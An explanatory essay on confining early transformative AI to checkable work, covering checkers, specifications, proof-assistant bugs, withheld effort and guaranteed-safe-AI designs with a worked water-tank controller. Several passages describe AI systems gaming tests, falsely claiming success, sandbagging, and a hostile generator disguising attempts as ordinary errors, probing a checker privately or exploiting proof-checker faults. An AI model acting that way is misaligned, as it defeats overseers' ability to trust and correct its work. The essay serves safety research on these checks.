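# Restricting Early Transformative AI to Work That Can Be Checked

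## What does it mean to trust AI only with work that can be checked?

Restricting early AI to checkable work is a proposal from AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. In the first years of very capable AI, people would use it only to produce things that somebody can verify, such as proofs, tested code and designs that pass a measurement. They would not use it for work that people must take on trust, such as advice on a country's strategy or an assurance that some other AI system is safe. Supporters reason that judging a piece of work is often much easier than judging whoever or whatever produced it.

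Early transformative AI means the first AI systems able to change the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, Karnofsky (2016) roughly defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed definition, an AI qualifies if it can perform every function of the human scientists behind a technology that sets off such a transition, or if it can do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016. It also qualifies if surveillance or weapons built on it drive the transition directly.

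By Karnofsky's definition, an AI with great ability in a few fields could be transformative, even if it didn't resemble a human mind or wasn't good at everything. The proposal depends on this point, because if an AI had to do all human work to count as transformative, banning unchecked work would come close to banning its use. Since a system that did only certain kinds of science might qualify, an AI that did only checkable work might too.

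### Generator, checker, specification

The generator is the AI system that produces a result. The checker is the person, program, proof assistant or experiment that accepts or rejects it. The specification is a precise statement of what a result must satisfy for the checker to accept it.

Specifications are harder to write than they look. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must run from smallest to largest. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, so the specification must also require that the output contain exactly the numbers that went in. Without that requirement, even a perfect checker would let the bad program through, which is called a false acceptance. False acceptances also happen when the checker makes a mistake. People who trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball judged its attempts from video,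 and they sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball.

Work is checkable if someone who does not trust its maker can judge the result reliably, using far fewer resources than doing the work would take. Joe Carlsmith explains the basic idea in *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* (2023), an essay on whether AI systems can hold back their abilities on such tasks. You can know that the AI did a task even if you could not do it yourself. In an example he borrows from Carl Shulman, you have no idea how to hack a particular computer, but you know that only someone who had hacked it could make a blue banana appear on its screen. If the banana appears, you know that the AI succeeded, even if you don't understand its method. Carlsmith adds in a note that the example would fail if the AI could tamper with your eyesight, so a real check has to rule out tricks of that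 kind. He also allows the checker to be a large group of people with a lot of time, money and help from other AI systems. A proposal to restrict AI to checkable work needs a tighter limit on these resources, because there is little reason to hand work over if checking it takes as much as doing it.

Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* distinguishes "output-focused" verification, which examines the thing produced, from "process-focused" verification, which examines how it was produced. A restaurant critic judging the food does the first, and a health inspector checking the kitchen does the second. Restricting AI to checkable work means relying as heavily as possible on output-focused verification.

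### Kinds of check, from strongest to weakest

The strongest check is a machine-checked proof. An AI system writes its argument in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, confirms that every step follows by fixed rules from earlier ones. It rejects the proof if there is any gap. Checking a proof this way is like checking a completed sudoku, which may take an hour to solve but which anyone can check in a couple of minutes. Proving that a program or design meets its specification is called formal verification. The main remaining doubt is whether the specification captures what people wanted. For example, a sorting program that always returns an empty list meets a specification that requires only sorted output.

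An automatic test tries the result on a selection of cases. In a machine-marked driving theory exam, for example, a candidate who gets 48 questions out of 50 right probably knows the rules of the road, although the exam did not cover most of them. Similarly, AI-written code can be required to pass a suite of tests before anyone adopts it. Unlike a proof, which covers every case, a test covers only a sample, so it can miss faults in the rest. A generator may also try to pass the tests without doing the task properly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default on coding tasks that had no honest solution. Impossible tasks are an extreme setting, and an attempt to cheat doesn't always get bad work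 accepted, but the figure is a reason to keep tests out of the generator's reach.

Physical measurement, the next kind of check, tests the real material, which a computer test leaves out. A kitchen scale can confirm that a bag holds a kilogram of flour, and a laboratory can pull a sample of an AI-designed alloy until it snaps and record the load. But an afternoon's test of one specimen doesn't establish that thousands of tonnes of the alloy will hold in a bridge for eighty years in the rain.

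An expert can check work by reading it, as a teacher does with an essay. For AI-written software, *Benchmarking real work* suggests asking a project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into it, whether they would accept the change. They may notice problems that a test would miss, such as code that is unreadable or duplicates something the project already has. But experts' time is expensive, and they can share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that was thought to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up.

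The last way to check an AI's work is to wait for the outcome, as with a weather forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, developed a version for an AI that answers questions such as what a company's share price will be in three months. An automated system stores the AI's answer *o*, waits until it can record the true value *F*, and then rewards the AI using a proper scoring rule. This is a formula whose expected value is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. A common one is −(*F* − *o*)², the negative of the squared error. The method works only if someone can eventually find out the true answer. For example, a prediction about whether a medical treatment will work can be checked only if someone tries the treatment and reports the result.

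Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong by changing the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A secret forecast had no effect on the company. Once investors and customers could see a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course for a profit of 6, with a public forecast of 6, therefore earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network learned only from the secret forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on the public ones did not.

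The actual outcome ranks last because it usually comes too late. Whether a bridge stands is the best evidence of its soundness, but people are usually driving across it by the time that evidence arrives. Waiting for the outcome protects people only if they can hold the work back, or try it somewhere harmless, until the outcome is known. The rest of the ranking is also rough, and a careful measurement is better than a careless set of tests.

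Checkability is a matter of degree. It depends on how reliable the check is, how much labor or money it takes, and how long it delays the result. Reliability is the easiest of these to overestimate. If a checker lets through one bad result in a hundred and a generator submits a hundred different bad results, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the checker's errors are independent. A team of mathematicians might referee a very long handwritten proof quite reliably but spend as many months on it as the proof took to write, so the proof would fall outside the definition of checkable work. A drug trial can be reliable, and cheap relative to the value of the drug, yet take years.

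### The rule

Under this proposal, an AI may do a task only if a check that meets a set standard accepts the result before anyone uses it. Someone must decide in advance how many false acceptances, how much cost and how much delay the standard allows, and it should be stricter where a bad result would do more damage. One error in twenty may be acceptable for product descriptions but is clearly unacceptable for reactor software. The hope is that a result that passes a good enough check is worth having whatever the AI's aims were.

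Under this restriction, an AI could repair a security hole, because engineers can rerun the attack, see that it now fails, and confirm that the program still does everything it did before. A company's ten-year strategy would be ruled out, because the only real check is to wait ten years. A summary of a thousand-page public inquiry is harder to classify. A reader can compare any sentence with the original in a minute, but can hardly tell whether the summary left out the most important finding without reading all thousand pages.

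A developer can apply the rule when deploying a model or when training it. Under a deployment restriction, the developer builds a general model, which can write persuasive letters and plan campaigns as well as prove theorems, but uses it only for checkable work. Under a training restriction, the developer trains the model so that it never acquires abilities outside the permitted work. The deployment restriction fits the general models that companies already build, but the model keeps its other abilities, and someone could use them later. The training restriction would remove that danger if it worked, but it is much harder to carry out, because the developer must find a way to teach theorem-proving or chip design without teaching the rest.

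### Terms from AI research

Researchers often sort tasks into crisp and fuzzy, a distinction that Bowkis and colleagues take from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear success criteria on which experts agree, while a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, does not. Some fuzzy work can still be checked. Anyone can tell at a glance whether an AI has correctly labelled a picture of a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. The difficult cases for the rule are the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, where human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. They also point out that tasks that look crisp can involve judgement calls. For example, an AI that searches another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for.

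Developers also use checks to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes that this kind of practice requires that the system can start over, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. He argues that AI advances fastest at skills that meet these conditions, such as mathematics and coding, and lags at strategic and creative work. If he is right, the restriction would confine AI largely to the work it already does best.

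A characteristic failure of the same process is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Training that rewards whatever the checker accepts will also reward bad work that the checker wrongly accepts. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports related behavior in ordinary use. In his experience, AI systems often oversell their work and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. This is one researcher's impression, but Bowkis and colleagues cite a consistent measurement from OpenAI, which found that its model GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success on impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

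Scheming is more serious than occasional reward hacking. A scheming system strategically pursues a hidden aim, whereas a system can hack a reward without any such plan. Bowkis and colleagues do not count isolated cheating as scheming. Some other writers use the word only for a system that behaves well in training in order to gain power later.

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more capable, and alignment research aims to make them pursue what people intend. Capabilities research includes a lot of what Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls "number-go-up" work, which is evaluated mainly by whether a clear metric improved. Alignment researchers mostly lack such a metric, because they cannot safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and see what happens.

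### Where the idea comes from

The proposal belongs to an older family of ideas for benefiting from a powerful AI while limiting what it does. One is the oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. A clever enough oracle could use its answers to persuade its keepers to release it. Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to remove the incentive to manipulate readers. In one of their designs, an automatic scorer occasionally receives the answer in secret and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle gets no reward, and its operators switch it off before anyone reads the answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. In the other design, the oracle may only pick from a short list of answers that its operators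 believe to be harmless. The first design already uses an automatic check to steer an AI that its designers assume to be hostile.

Tool AI, a related idea, is software that offers information or options and leaves every action to a person. In the slides *AI safety*, Armstrong lists it among the proposed remedies but notes that a tool might turn into a maximiser, a system that pushes towards some goal without limit. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed replacing the picture of a single all-purpose agent with a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task. He gave language translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe. Oracles, tools and services all limit the form that an AI's activity takes. The checkable-work rule limits which results people may use, and it could apply to any of them.

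The rule is easy to state, but its value depends on several things that are still in dispute. A check has to work even when the AI is more capable than the checker and may have different goals. Proofs are the strongest checks available, but it is unclear how far they extend beyond software into the physical world. It is also unclear how much of the economy's work the rule would allow, and whether that work would be enough to protect people from other, unrestricted AI. If alignment research can't be checked, the restriction might give people more time to solve alignment but prevent them from using AI to do it. A general model might still do damage even if all the work it delivers passes, and researchers have not settled whether training could produce a model with only the permitted skills. Another open question is how much a company or country would lose by following the rule, and who could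 make its rivals do the same.

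## Why would checking the work make the worker's motives matter less?

The argument that a good enough check makes the AI's aims unimportant has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The checker accepts a result only if it meets the specification.
2. Any result that meets the specification is safe to use.
3. People use only results that the checker has accepted.
4. Therefore every result that people use is safe.

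None of these steps depends on who made the result. If someone you distrust tells you that 8,051 is 83 × 97, you can check by multiplying the two numbers, whatever their reason for telling you. The generator's motives affect only which results it submits, and the first two premises cover every possible result, including the ones a hostile generator would choose.

Logicians call a checker sound if it never accepts a bad result, and complete if it accepts every good one. The safety argument needs only soundness, because rejecting a good result wastes some work but doesn't let anything false through. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system built on this principle, in which AI agents wrote all the code and proofs. The system does not rely on trusting the agents or the solvers, which are programs that answer logical questions such as whether any input could break a rule.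 It accepts a solver's answer only with a certificate, a record of the reasoning that a small checker can check.

The argument covers only the results that a generator delivers. A generator could also do damage while it works, and no check on the finished product would prevent that.

### What happens when a premise fails

The first premise fails if the checker has a bug, and even proof assistants have bugs. The proof assistant Lean relies on a kernel, a small program that does the final check on each proof. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers (2026) fixed a fault that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later they fixed another, which Ramana Kumar had found (Lean's developers, 2026).

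A second checker helps less against a deliberate attacker than against accidental errors. If two checkers each miss one bad result in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But an attacker can design a result to get past both. A separate checker called nanoda did not have the new Lean fault, but it had a different one, since fixed, and Kumar demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both faults.

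The third premise can fail even if the kernel works properly, because people act on what the screen shows them. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsense proof of the theorem that Lean displayed as if it had been checked. The fault was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text. Philipp's team attacked their own system and found a similar gap, in which an altered program printed "verified" for a proof that the checker had rejected.

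People found these faults by looking for them, and Lean's developers have fixed all three of theirs. The faults do not mean that machine-checked proofs are usually wrong. But a proof checker can be right about a vast number of honest proofs and still accept a false one built to exploit a bug, so its record on honest work is little evidence of how it would handle a dishonest generator.

### A good result and a harmless one

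The second premise does not distinguish between checking that a result works and checking that it does no harm. A trial can show within weeks that a drug lowers blood pressure, but it may take twenty years to find out whether the drug causes cancer. A recipe for a nerve agent can pass every test of whether it works and still be dangerous.

Philipp gives an example from his own checkers, whose specification requires that any proof they accept has a true conclusion. A checker could meet this requirement, secretly copy its input to an outsider, and still pass every automatic check. Philipp did not build this backdoor, but the specification allows it. Only a person reviewing the specification could close the gap, perhaps by adding a rule about where data may go.

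A proof may also cover only part of a program. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* reported faults in lean-zip, a file-compression program with correctness proofs in Lean. Automated testing with malformed files revealed a way to disable the archive reader, which had no specification. It also revealed a memory error in the underlying Lean software that a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger.

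Checking that work is harmless is sometimes easier than checking that it is good. A program on a computer with no network connection and no other way out can't send anyone's data anywhere, whatever its code contains. Every legal move in a chess game is harmless, although most are bad moves. The safety argument depends only on the check for harm. The check for quality can be less strict, provided that a poor result would only disappoint people.

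### Repeated attempts

Suppose a checker accepts every good result and misses 1 in 1,000 bad ones. If a careless generator gets 1% of its results wrong, the chance that a given result is both bad and accepted is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which would be low enough for many purposes.

Now suppose a generator wants to get something bad accepted and submits 1,000 different bad results to the same checker. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

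The careless generator also submits about 1,000 bad results eventually, but it needs about 100,000 submissions to do so. Its accepted errors will also be accidents, many of them trivial, whereas a hostile generator can make all 1,000 of its attempts as damaging as possible. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a similar distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They expect ordinary testing to reduce an AI's mistakes as effectively as it reduces people's. They treat an AI knowingly giving wrong answers that survive scrutiny as a separate and harder problem.

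The operators can do a great deal about the 63%. If they shut the generator off the first time they catch it, it gets a bad result through only if its first attempt succeeds, and the chance of that is 0.1%. The risk grows with the number of attempts they allow:

| Bad results submitted before shutdown | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

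A checker that merely sends rejected work back for another try is therefore much weaker than one whose rejections lead somebody to act.

Acting on rejections is harder than it looks in the table. The checker would catch the careless generator about once in every 100 results, and no company would abandon a useful system each time it made a mistake. The operators therefore have to investigate whether a rejected result was an error or a deliberate attempt to get bad work accepted. A patient generator could make this difficult by disguising its attempts as ordinary errors and submitting them only as often as such errors occur. Its motives therefore still matter, but only for the small share of work that fails the check.

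A generator might also test proofs in private. Lean is free to download, and a generator with its own copy could try 1,000 false proofs and submit only the one that passes. The operators would not see the failed attempts. They can prevent this by keeping the checker on a separate computer or by recording every run.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without any bad intent, because it also rewards the cheats that the checker misses. If developers respond to each detected cheat by training against the same checker, they may get a system that cheats only in ways the checker misses. A sensible precaution is to keep a second checker out of training and use it only to find what the first one missed.

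The 63% figure also assumes that the generator learns nothing from its failures. One that studied each rejection could do better. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) addresses part of this problem, for checkers that judge a chain of reasoning one step at a time. The generator revises its work after each decision, so the checker's earlier decisions affect what it sees later. The paper therefore proves a guarantee for the whole exchange, and finds that such a checker can turn a weak generator into a highly accurate one. But the generator itself stays fixed throughout, so the guarantee doesn't cover one that changes its behaviour to exploit the checker.

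### Is checking easier than producing?

Alignment researchers disagree about how many tasks are easier to check than to do.

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but confirming a correct answer takes a split second. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though no one has proved, that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

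Interactive proofs go further, because they work even when there is no short solution to inspect and the other party may be lying. Suppose you are colour-blind. Two balls look identical to you, but a friend claims they are different colours. You hold the balls behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, and ask your friend whether you did. If the balls are the same colour, your friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Because the coin tosses are new each time, earlier attempts don't help with later ones, and the chance of passing the whole test at least once in 1,000 attempts is still only about 0.1%.

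A theorem from around 1990 shows that interactive proofs exist for every question a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if settling it would take an astronomically long time. A modest computer that can toss coins can do the checking. This is promising for checking a much more capable AI, but the theorem applies only to claims in exact mathematical form, and the party giving the proof may need enormous computing power.

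In a 2022 essay on where he agreed and disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. He was responding to the claim by Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, that people could not check the kind of AI output that would decide the world's future. In the discussion that followed, Christiano said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea they could not have come up with, and that confirming a new computer chip works is much easier than building it. He also set conditions. For example, a person checking software should be able to run it, ask for explanations and require good tests.

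An AI can also help the person who checks. People often miss bugs in a long program, but Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that confirming a bug another AI has pointed out is much easier than finding it.

Measurements on AI systems give this view some support, though less than they seem to. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three AI models answer difficult open-ended mathematics questions and then judge each step of their own answers. By human experts' assessment, the models consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right. But a checker that approved every step would score the same on both measures, because it would be correct only about the steps that were right. The result therefore shows only that the models did better than a checker that approves everything, which is a low standard.

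*Variation in Verification* (2025) used the same checker, an older model called GPT-4o, with different generators. Checking improved results most for weak and middling generators. This may be partly because strong generators leave fewer errors to catch, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a fixed checker stays equally useful as generators improve.

Critics reply that these examples are selected. Solutions to NP problems are easy to confirm by definition, so they aren't evidence of how common such problems are. For some tasks, producing the work is easier than checking it. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Defenders rightly answer this example by pointing out that the checker doesn't have to judge every program. It can accept only programs that obviously stop or come with a proof that they do, and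 send back the rest. This rejects some useful work but is still safe, as long as the checker knows when it is unsure and isn't fooled by a bad result that looks fine.

Faulty work can be accepted even when nobody is dishonest. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw.

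The best-known critic is John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he describes looking at his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator. He expects that researching any one of them in depth would usually reveal flaws he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to avoid these flaws. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020), he argues that Jeff Bezos could not buy a cure for cancer even if someone knew how to produce one, because Bezos could not tell that person from the thousands who wrongly claim to know.

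Wentworth's argument requires only that the manufacturer be indifferent, not hostile. That makes it stronger, because it would apply even to AI systems with no secret aims. His cancer cure is a poor example of something that can't be checked, since a trial would eventually show whether a treatment worked. His argument is really about choosing whom to fund before there is a result. The refrigerator example shows what happens when a buyer spends an hour on a decision. As one reader replied, a buyer has far less time and money than it would take to find every possible improvement. But a testing laboratory could measure the refrigerator's temperature, noise and power use for a million buyers.

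Part of Wentworth's argument still holds, because the laboratory would measure only what somebody had thought to measure. He gives the example of hiring a contractor to write part of an app. Formally verifying the code would require a specification, which he says would take at least as much work to write as the code itself. AI can reduce that work. In Philipp's system, the agents also wrote the specifications, and a person only had to review them. But knowing what to ask for would still be difficult. Wentworth's main concern is alignment research, where, as Carlsmith points out, mistakes in evaluation might matter more than in other fields.

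The restriction doesn't require Christiano to be right about most work. It can limit the AI to tasks where checking is known to be easier than doing the work, such as factoring numbers or repairing a specific security hole. Wentworth's objection matters more when deciding which tasks to permit. Someone who doesn't know what can go wrong with a task may not realise that it is hard to check, and could permit it by mistake.

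### Withheld effort

A check can show that a result is valid without showing that it is the best the system could do. Suppose a company asks an AI to speed up a program, and tests confirm that the new version runs 10% faster. The tests would give the same results even if the AI had known how to make the program 40% faster.

This doesn't break the safety argument, because the slower version is still safe to use. But it matters if people are relying on the AI's best work. An AI searching for security holes might report nine real ones and keep quiet about a tenth. Engineers could confirm each report in minutes, as Leike suggests, and still not know about the tenth, because they would have to examine everything to be sure that no holes were left.

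For some problems, the AI can prove that its answer is the best. If each crate holds three boxes and you ask for the fewest crates that will hold ten, you can easily check that four are enough, and the AI can prove that three are too few because they hold only nine. Without such a proof, the claim that an answer is the best is unverified. Philipp found that a widely used solver, clasp, sometimes reported that it had found the best answer when a better one existed, so his system also requires a certificate for such claims. But nobody knows how to write a certificate showing that a cancer drug is the best possible or that an AI chip is the fastest possible.

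Developers can try to draw out an ability the AI is hiding by training it on tasks whose results they can check and rewarding better results more. Carlsmith's "no sandbagging" hypothesis is roughly that this usually works when the AI has the ability. The AI has to show its full ability at least occasionally, though, or there is nothing for the reward to strengthen. Developers can also give the same task to several AI systems and take the best answer. This works better if the systems come from different developers. Philipp warns that agents built on the same model may make the same errors, and they might also hold back in the same way.

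A generator also has some freedom to choose among valid results. If twenty designs for a power station would all pass inspection, an AI with its own aims could submit the one that only it knows how to maintain. The buyer can ask for several designs, or require one that an ordinary engineering firm could maintain, but somebody has to think of that requirement before the inspection begins.

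## How do the formal-methods proposals intend to guarantee safety?

The formal-methods proposals describe the relevant part of the world in mathematics. A person or an AI then proves that, under this description, the AI's actions can't cause the harm in question, or that the chance of harm is below a stated limit. The description is needed because the harm can happen outside the computer. A proof that a program sorts lists correctly only has to cover the program, but a proof that a pump controller won't flood a factory also has to account for leaks and rain.

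If this worked, it would make many more kinds of work checkable. People could approve an action before anyone took it, instead of waiting to see how it turned out.

### World model, specification and certificate

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the idea. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The paper argues that testing isn't enough to establish that an AI is safe. Its example is ChatGPT, which testers examined for months but whose safeguards users got round within a day of its release.

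In these proposals, an AI system counts as guaranteed safe if it comes with a numerical safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the outside world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes how far the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

A world model takes the present situation and an action, and returns what could happen next. Sometimes it can give probabilities, such as a 10% chance of rain, but where nobody knows the odds, it can just list the possibilities. For example, if a pedestrian might stop or cross in front of a car, the model can include both, and the verifier must show that the car is safe either way. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour in general, because a model that predicted people accurately would be an AI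 of roughly human ability.

In the formal definition, the policy π is the rule the AI uses to choose its actions, and *m* is the world model. The specification ψ assigns the pair a number ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if it falls in a range people have agreed to accept.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives an example specification that requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. An AI running a hospital's power supply could meet this specification while ignoring a failure it could have prevented, because the patients would also have been harmed if it had done nothing.

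Finding the proof may require a very capable AI, but the AI outputs the proof as a certificate that a much simpler program checks. The solvers in Philipp's system work the same way.

### A proof about a tank

Suppose a tank should hold about 5 metres of water. At each step a controller measures the level *x* and corrects half of the error, so the next level is *x* − 0.5(*x* − 5) + *d*, where *d* is the change in level caused by rain or a leak. The world model is this formula and the assumption that *d* stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The specification is that the level stays between 4 and 6.

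The formula simplifies to 0.5*x* + 2.5 + *d*, and the proof takes two lines:

- If *x* is at most 6, the next level is at most 3 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 6.
- If *x* is at least 4, the next level is at least 2 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 4.

A level between 4 and 6 is therefore still between 4 and 6 one step later. By induction, a level that starts in that range is still there after two steps, three steps, and so on forever.

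The certificate is the claim that the level can't leave the band from 4 to 6, and the checker confirms it with two sums. If an AI falsely claimed that the level would stay between 4.2 and 5.8, the checker would find that a level of 5.8 can be followed by 2.9 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 5.9, and would reject the claim. Dalrymple suggests using failures like this as extra training examples, so that the AI learns to produce controllers that pass.

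### One decision, from proposal to fallback

Nobody needs a highly capable AI to correct half of an error. But the simple controller can make it safe to use one.

Dalrymple describes an arrangement that engineers call a black-box simplex architecture. For example, a water company might want an AI to run its pumps because it predicts electricity prices well, but nobody can follow the AI's reasoning. The company keeps its simple controller as a backup. Before each of the AI's actions, a checker tests whether the backup could still keep the tank safe afterwards.

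Suppose the level is 5.6 and electricity is cheap, so the AI proposes to pump in another metre of water. According to the world model, the level would then be between 6.1 and 7.1. The checker rejects the proposal, and the backup instead lowers the level by 0.3, which is half of 0.6. Including the disturbance, this leaves the level between 4.8 and 5.8.

Suppose the AI had proposed to let out 0.8 metres. The level would end up between 4.3 and 5.3 metres. That whole range is inside the band where the backup is known to work, so the checker allows the proposal.

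If the check doesn't finish in time, the system treats this as a refusal and the backup takes over. This is safe because an earlier check has already shown that the backup can handle the tank's current state. If the new action passes, it leaves the tank in another state the backup can handle, so the same reasoning applies at the next step. The proof is again by induction.

Even an AI that wanted to flood the building could only move the water level between 4 and 6. It could still waste a lot of electricity, because the specification doesn't limit how much it uses.

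The alternative is to verify the AI's whole policy once, before anyone switches it on. Dalrymple wants this proof to cover every starting condition the AI might plausibly meet. This removes the need for a fast check at every step, but a proof about everything a large neural network might do is much harder to find than a proof about one action.

### When the world model is wrong

Suppose a storm actually raises the disturbance to 0.8 and keeps it there. If the level starts at 5, it rises to 5.8, 6.2, 6.4 and 6.5 over the first four steps. It keeps rising towards 6.6, where the controller removes exactly as much water as the storm adds, since 0.5 × 6.6 + 2.5 + 0.8 = 6.6. If the top of the tank is at 6.3, the tank overflows at the third step.

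The proof was correct, and no checker could have found a fault in it. It was about a tank whose disturbances never exceed 0.5.

With a limit of 0.8 in the world model, the company would have known that this controller guarantees only a level between 3.4 and 6.6. It could then have built a taller tank, or installed stronger pumps that corrected the whole error at each step, which would have kept the level between 4.2 and 5.8. A more cautious model makes the guarantee more reliable but harder or more expensive to get.

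Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the model is wrong while the system is running. This is easy for the tank because the controller makes no correction at a level of 5, so a next reading of 5.8 means the disturbance was 0.8. The monitor can raise the alarm while the level is still in the permitted band, and an emergency system can shut the inlet. But if the level had been 6 when the storm began, the next reading would have been 6.3, and the first warning would have come as the water reached the top.

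The emergency system also needs a world model, preferably one with weaker assumptions, because it takes over when the main model's assumptions have failed. Switching off isn't always safe. For example, a self-driving car whose controller shuts down on a motorway still has to stop safely.

Small doubts about a model add up over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the controller acts once a minute and ε is 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed probability is about 87% over a day and only 36% over a week, though the tank may well do better. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. This makes each proof easier, but it reduces the accumulated doubt only if someone improves the model between approvals.

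Anyone who relies on such a guarantee has to trust that the world model covers every effect that matters and that the specification describes the harm they care about. They also have to trust the system's sensors and computers, and the small program that checks the certificate. They don't have to trust the AI that acts or the AI that finds the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world. A world model at least puts them in writing, where a regulator can dispute them. The main objection to the approach is that people may not be able to write accurate models of anything much messier than a tank.

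### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked as intended. The term "fuzzing" appears in two of the grades and means feeding a system many automatically generated inputs to try to make it fail.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No numerical guarantee |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
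| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested against models that people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks defining some of the concepts | Fuzzing from outside the system |
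| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written rules whose parts people have all audited | Fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | A combination of levels 5 and 6 |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
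| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The authors think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. They consider it helpful but not necessary for humans to be able to read the proofs, because a short program can check them.

The lowest and highest levels of its scale, 0 and 5, have no world model. At level 0 this is because nobody has written down the assumptions about the world. Level 5 guarantees don't need any. For example, a correct sorting program puts its output in order whatever happens outside it.

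A high level on one component doesn't make up for a low level on another. A level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator is precise, but it applies only to the simulator, which nobody understands. Levels can also differ within one system, and the paper predicts better models of machinery than of people.

A DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order, shows how much depends on the specification. It is fairly easy to specify that the machine must never make any known pathogen on a fixed list, and the authors count this among the tasks within easy reach. They also propose a machine that would refuse any sequence someone could use to make something harmful. That requires far more than a list, because the machine would need a world model of how molecular structure causes disease.

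### Proof-carrying code and provably compliant hardware

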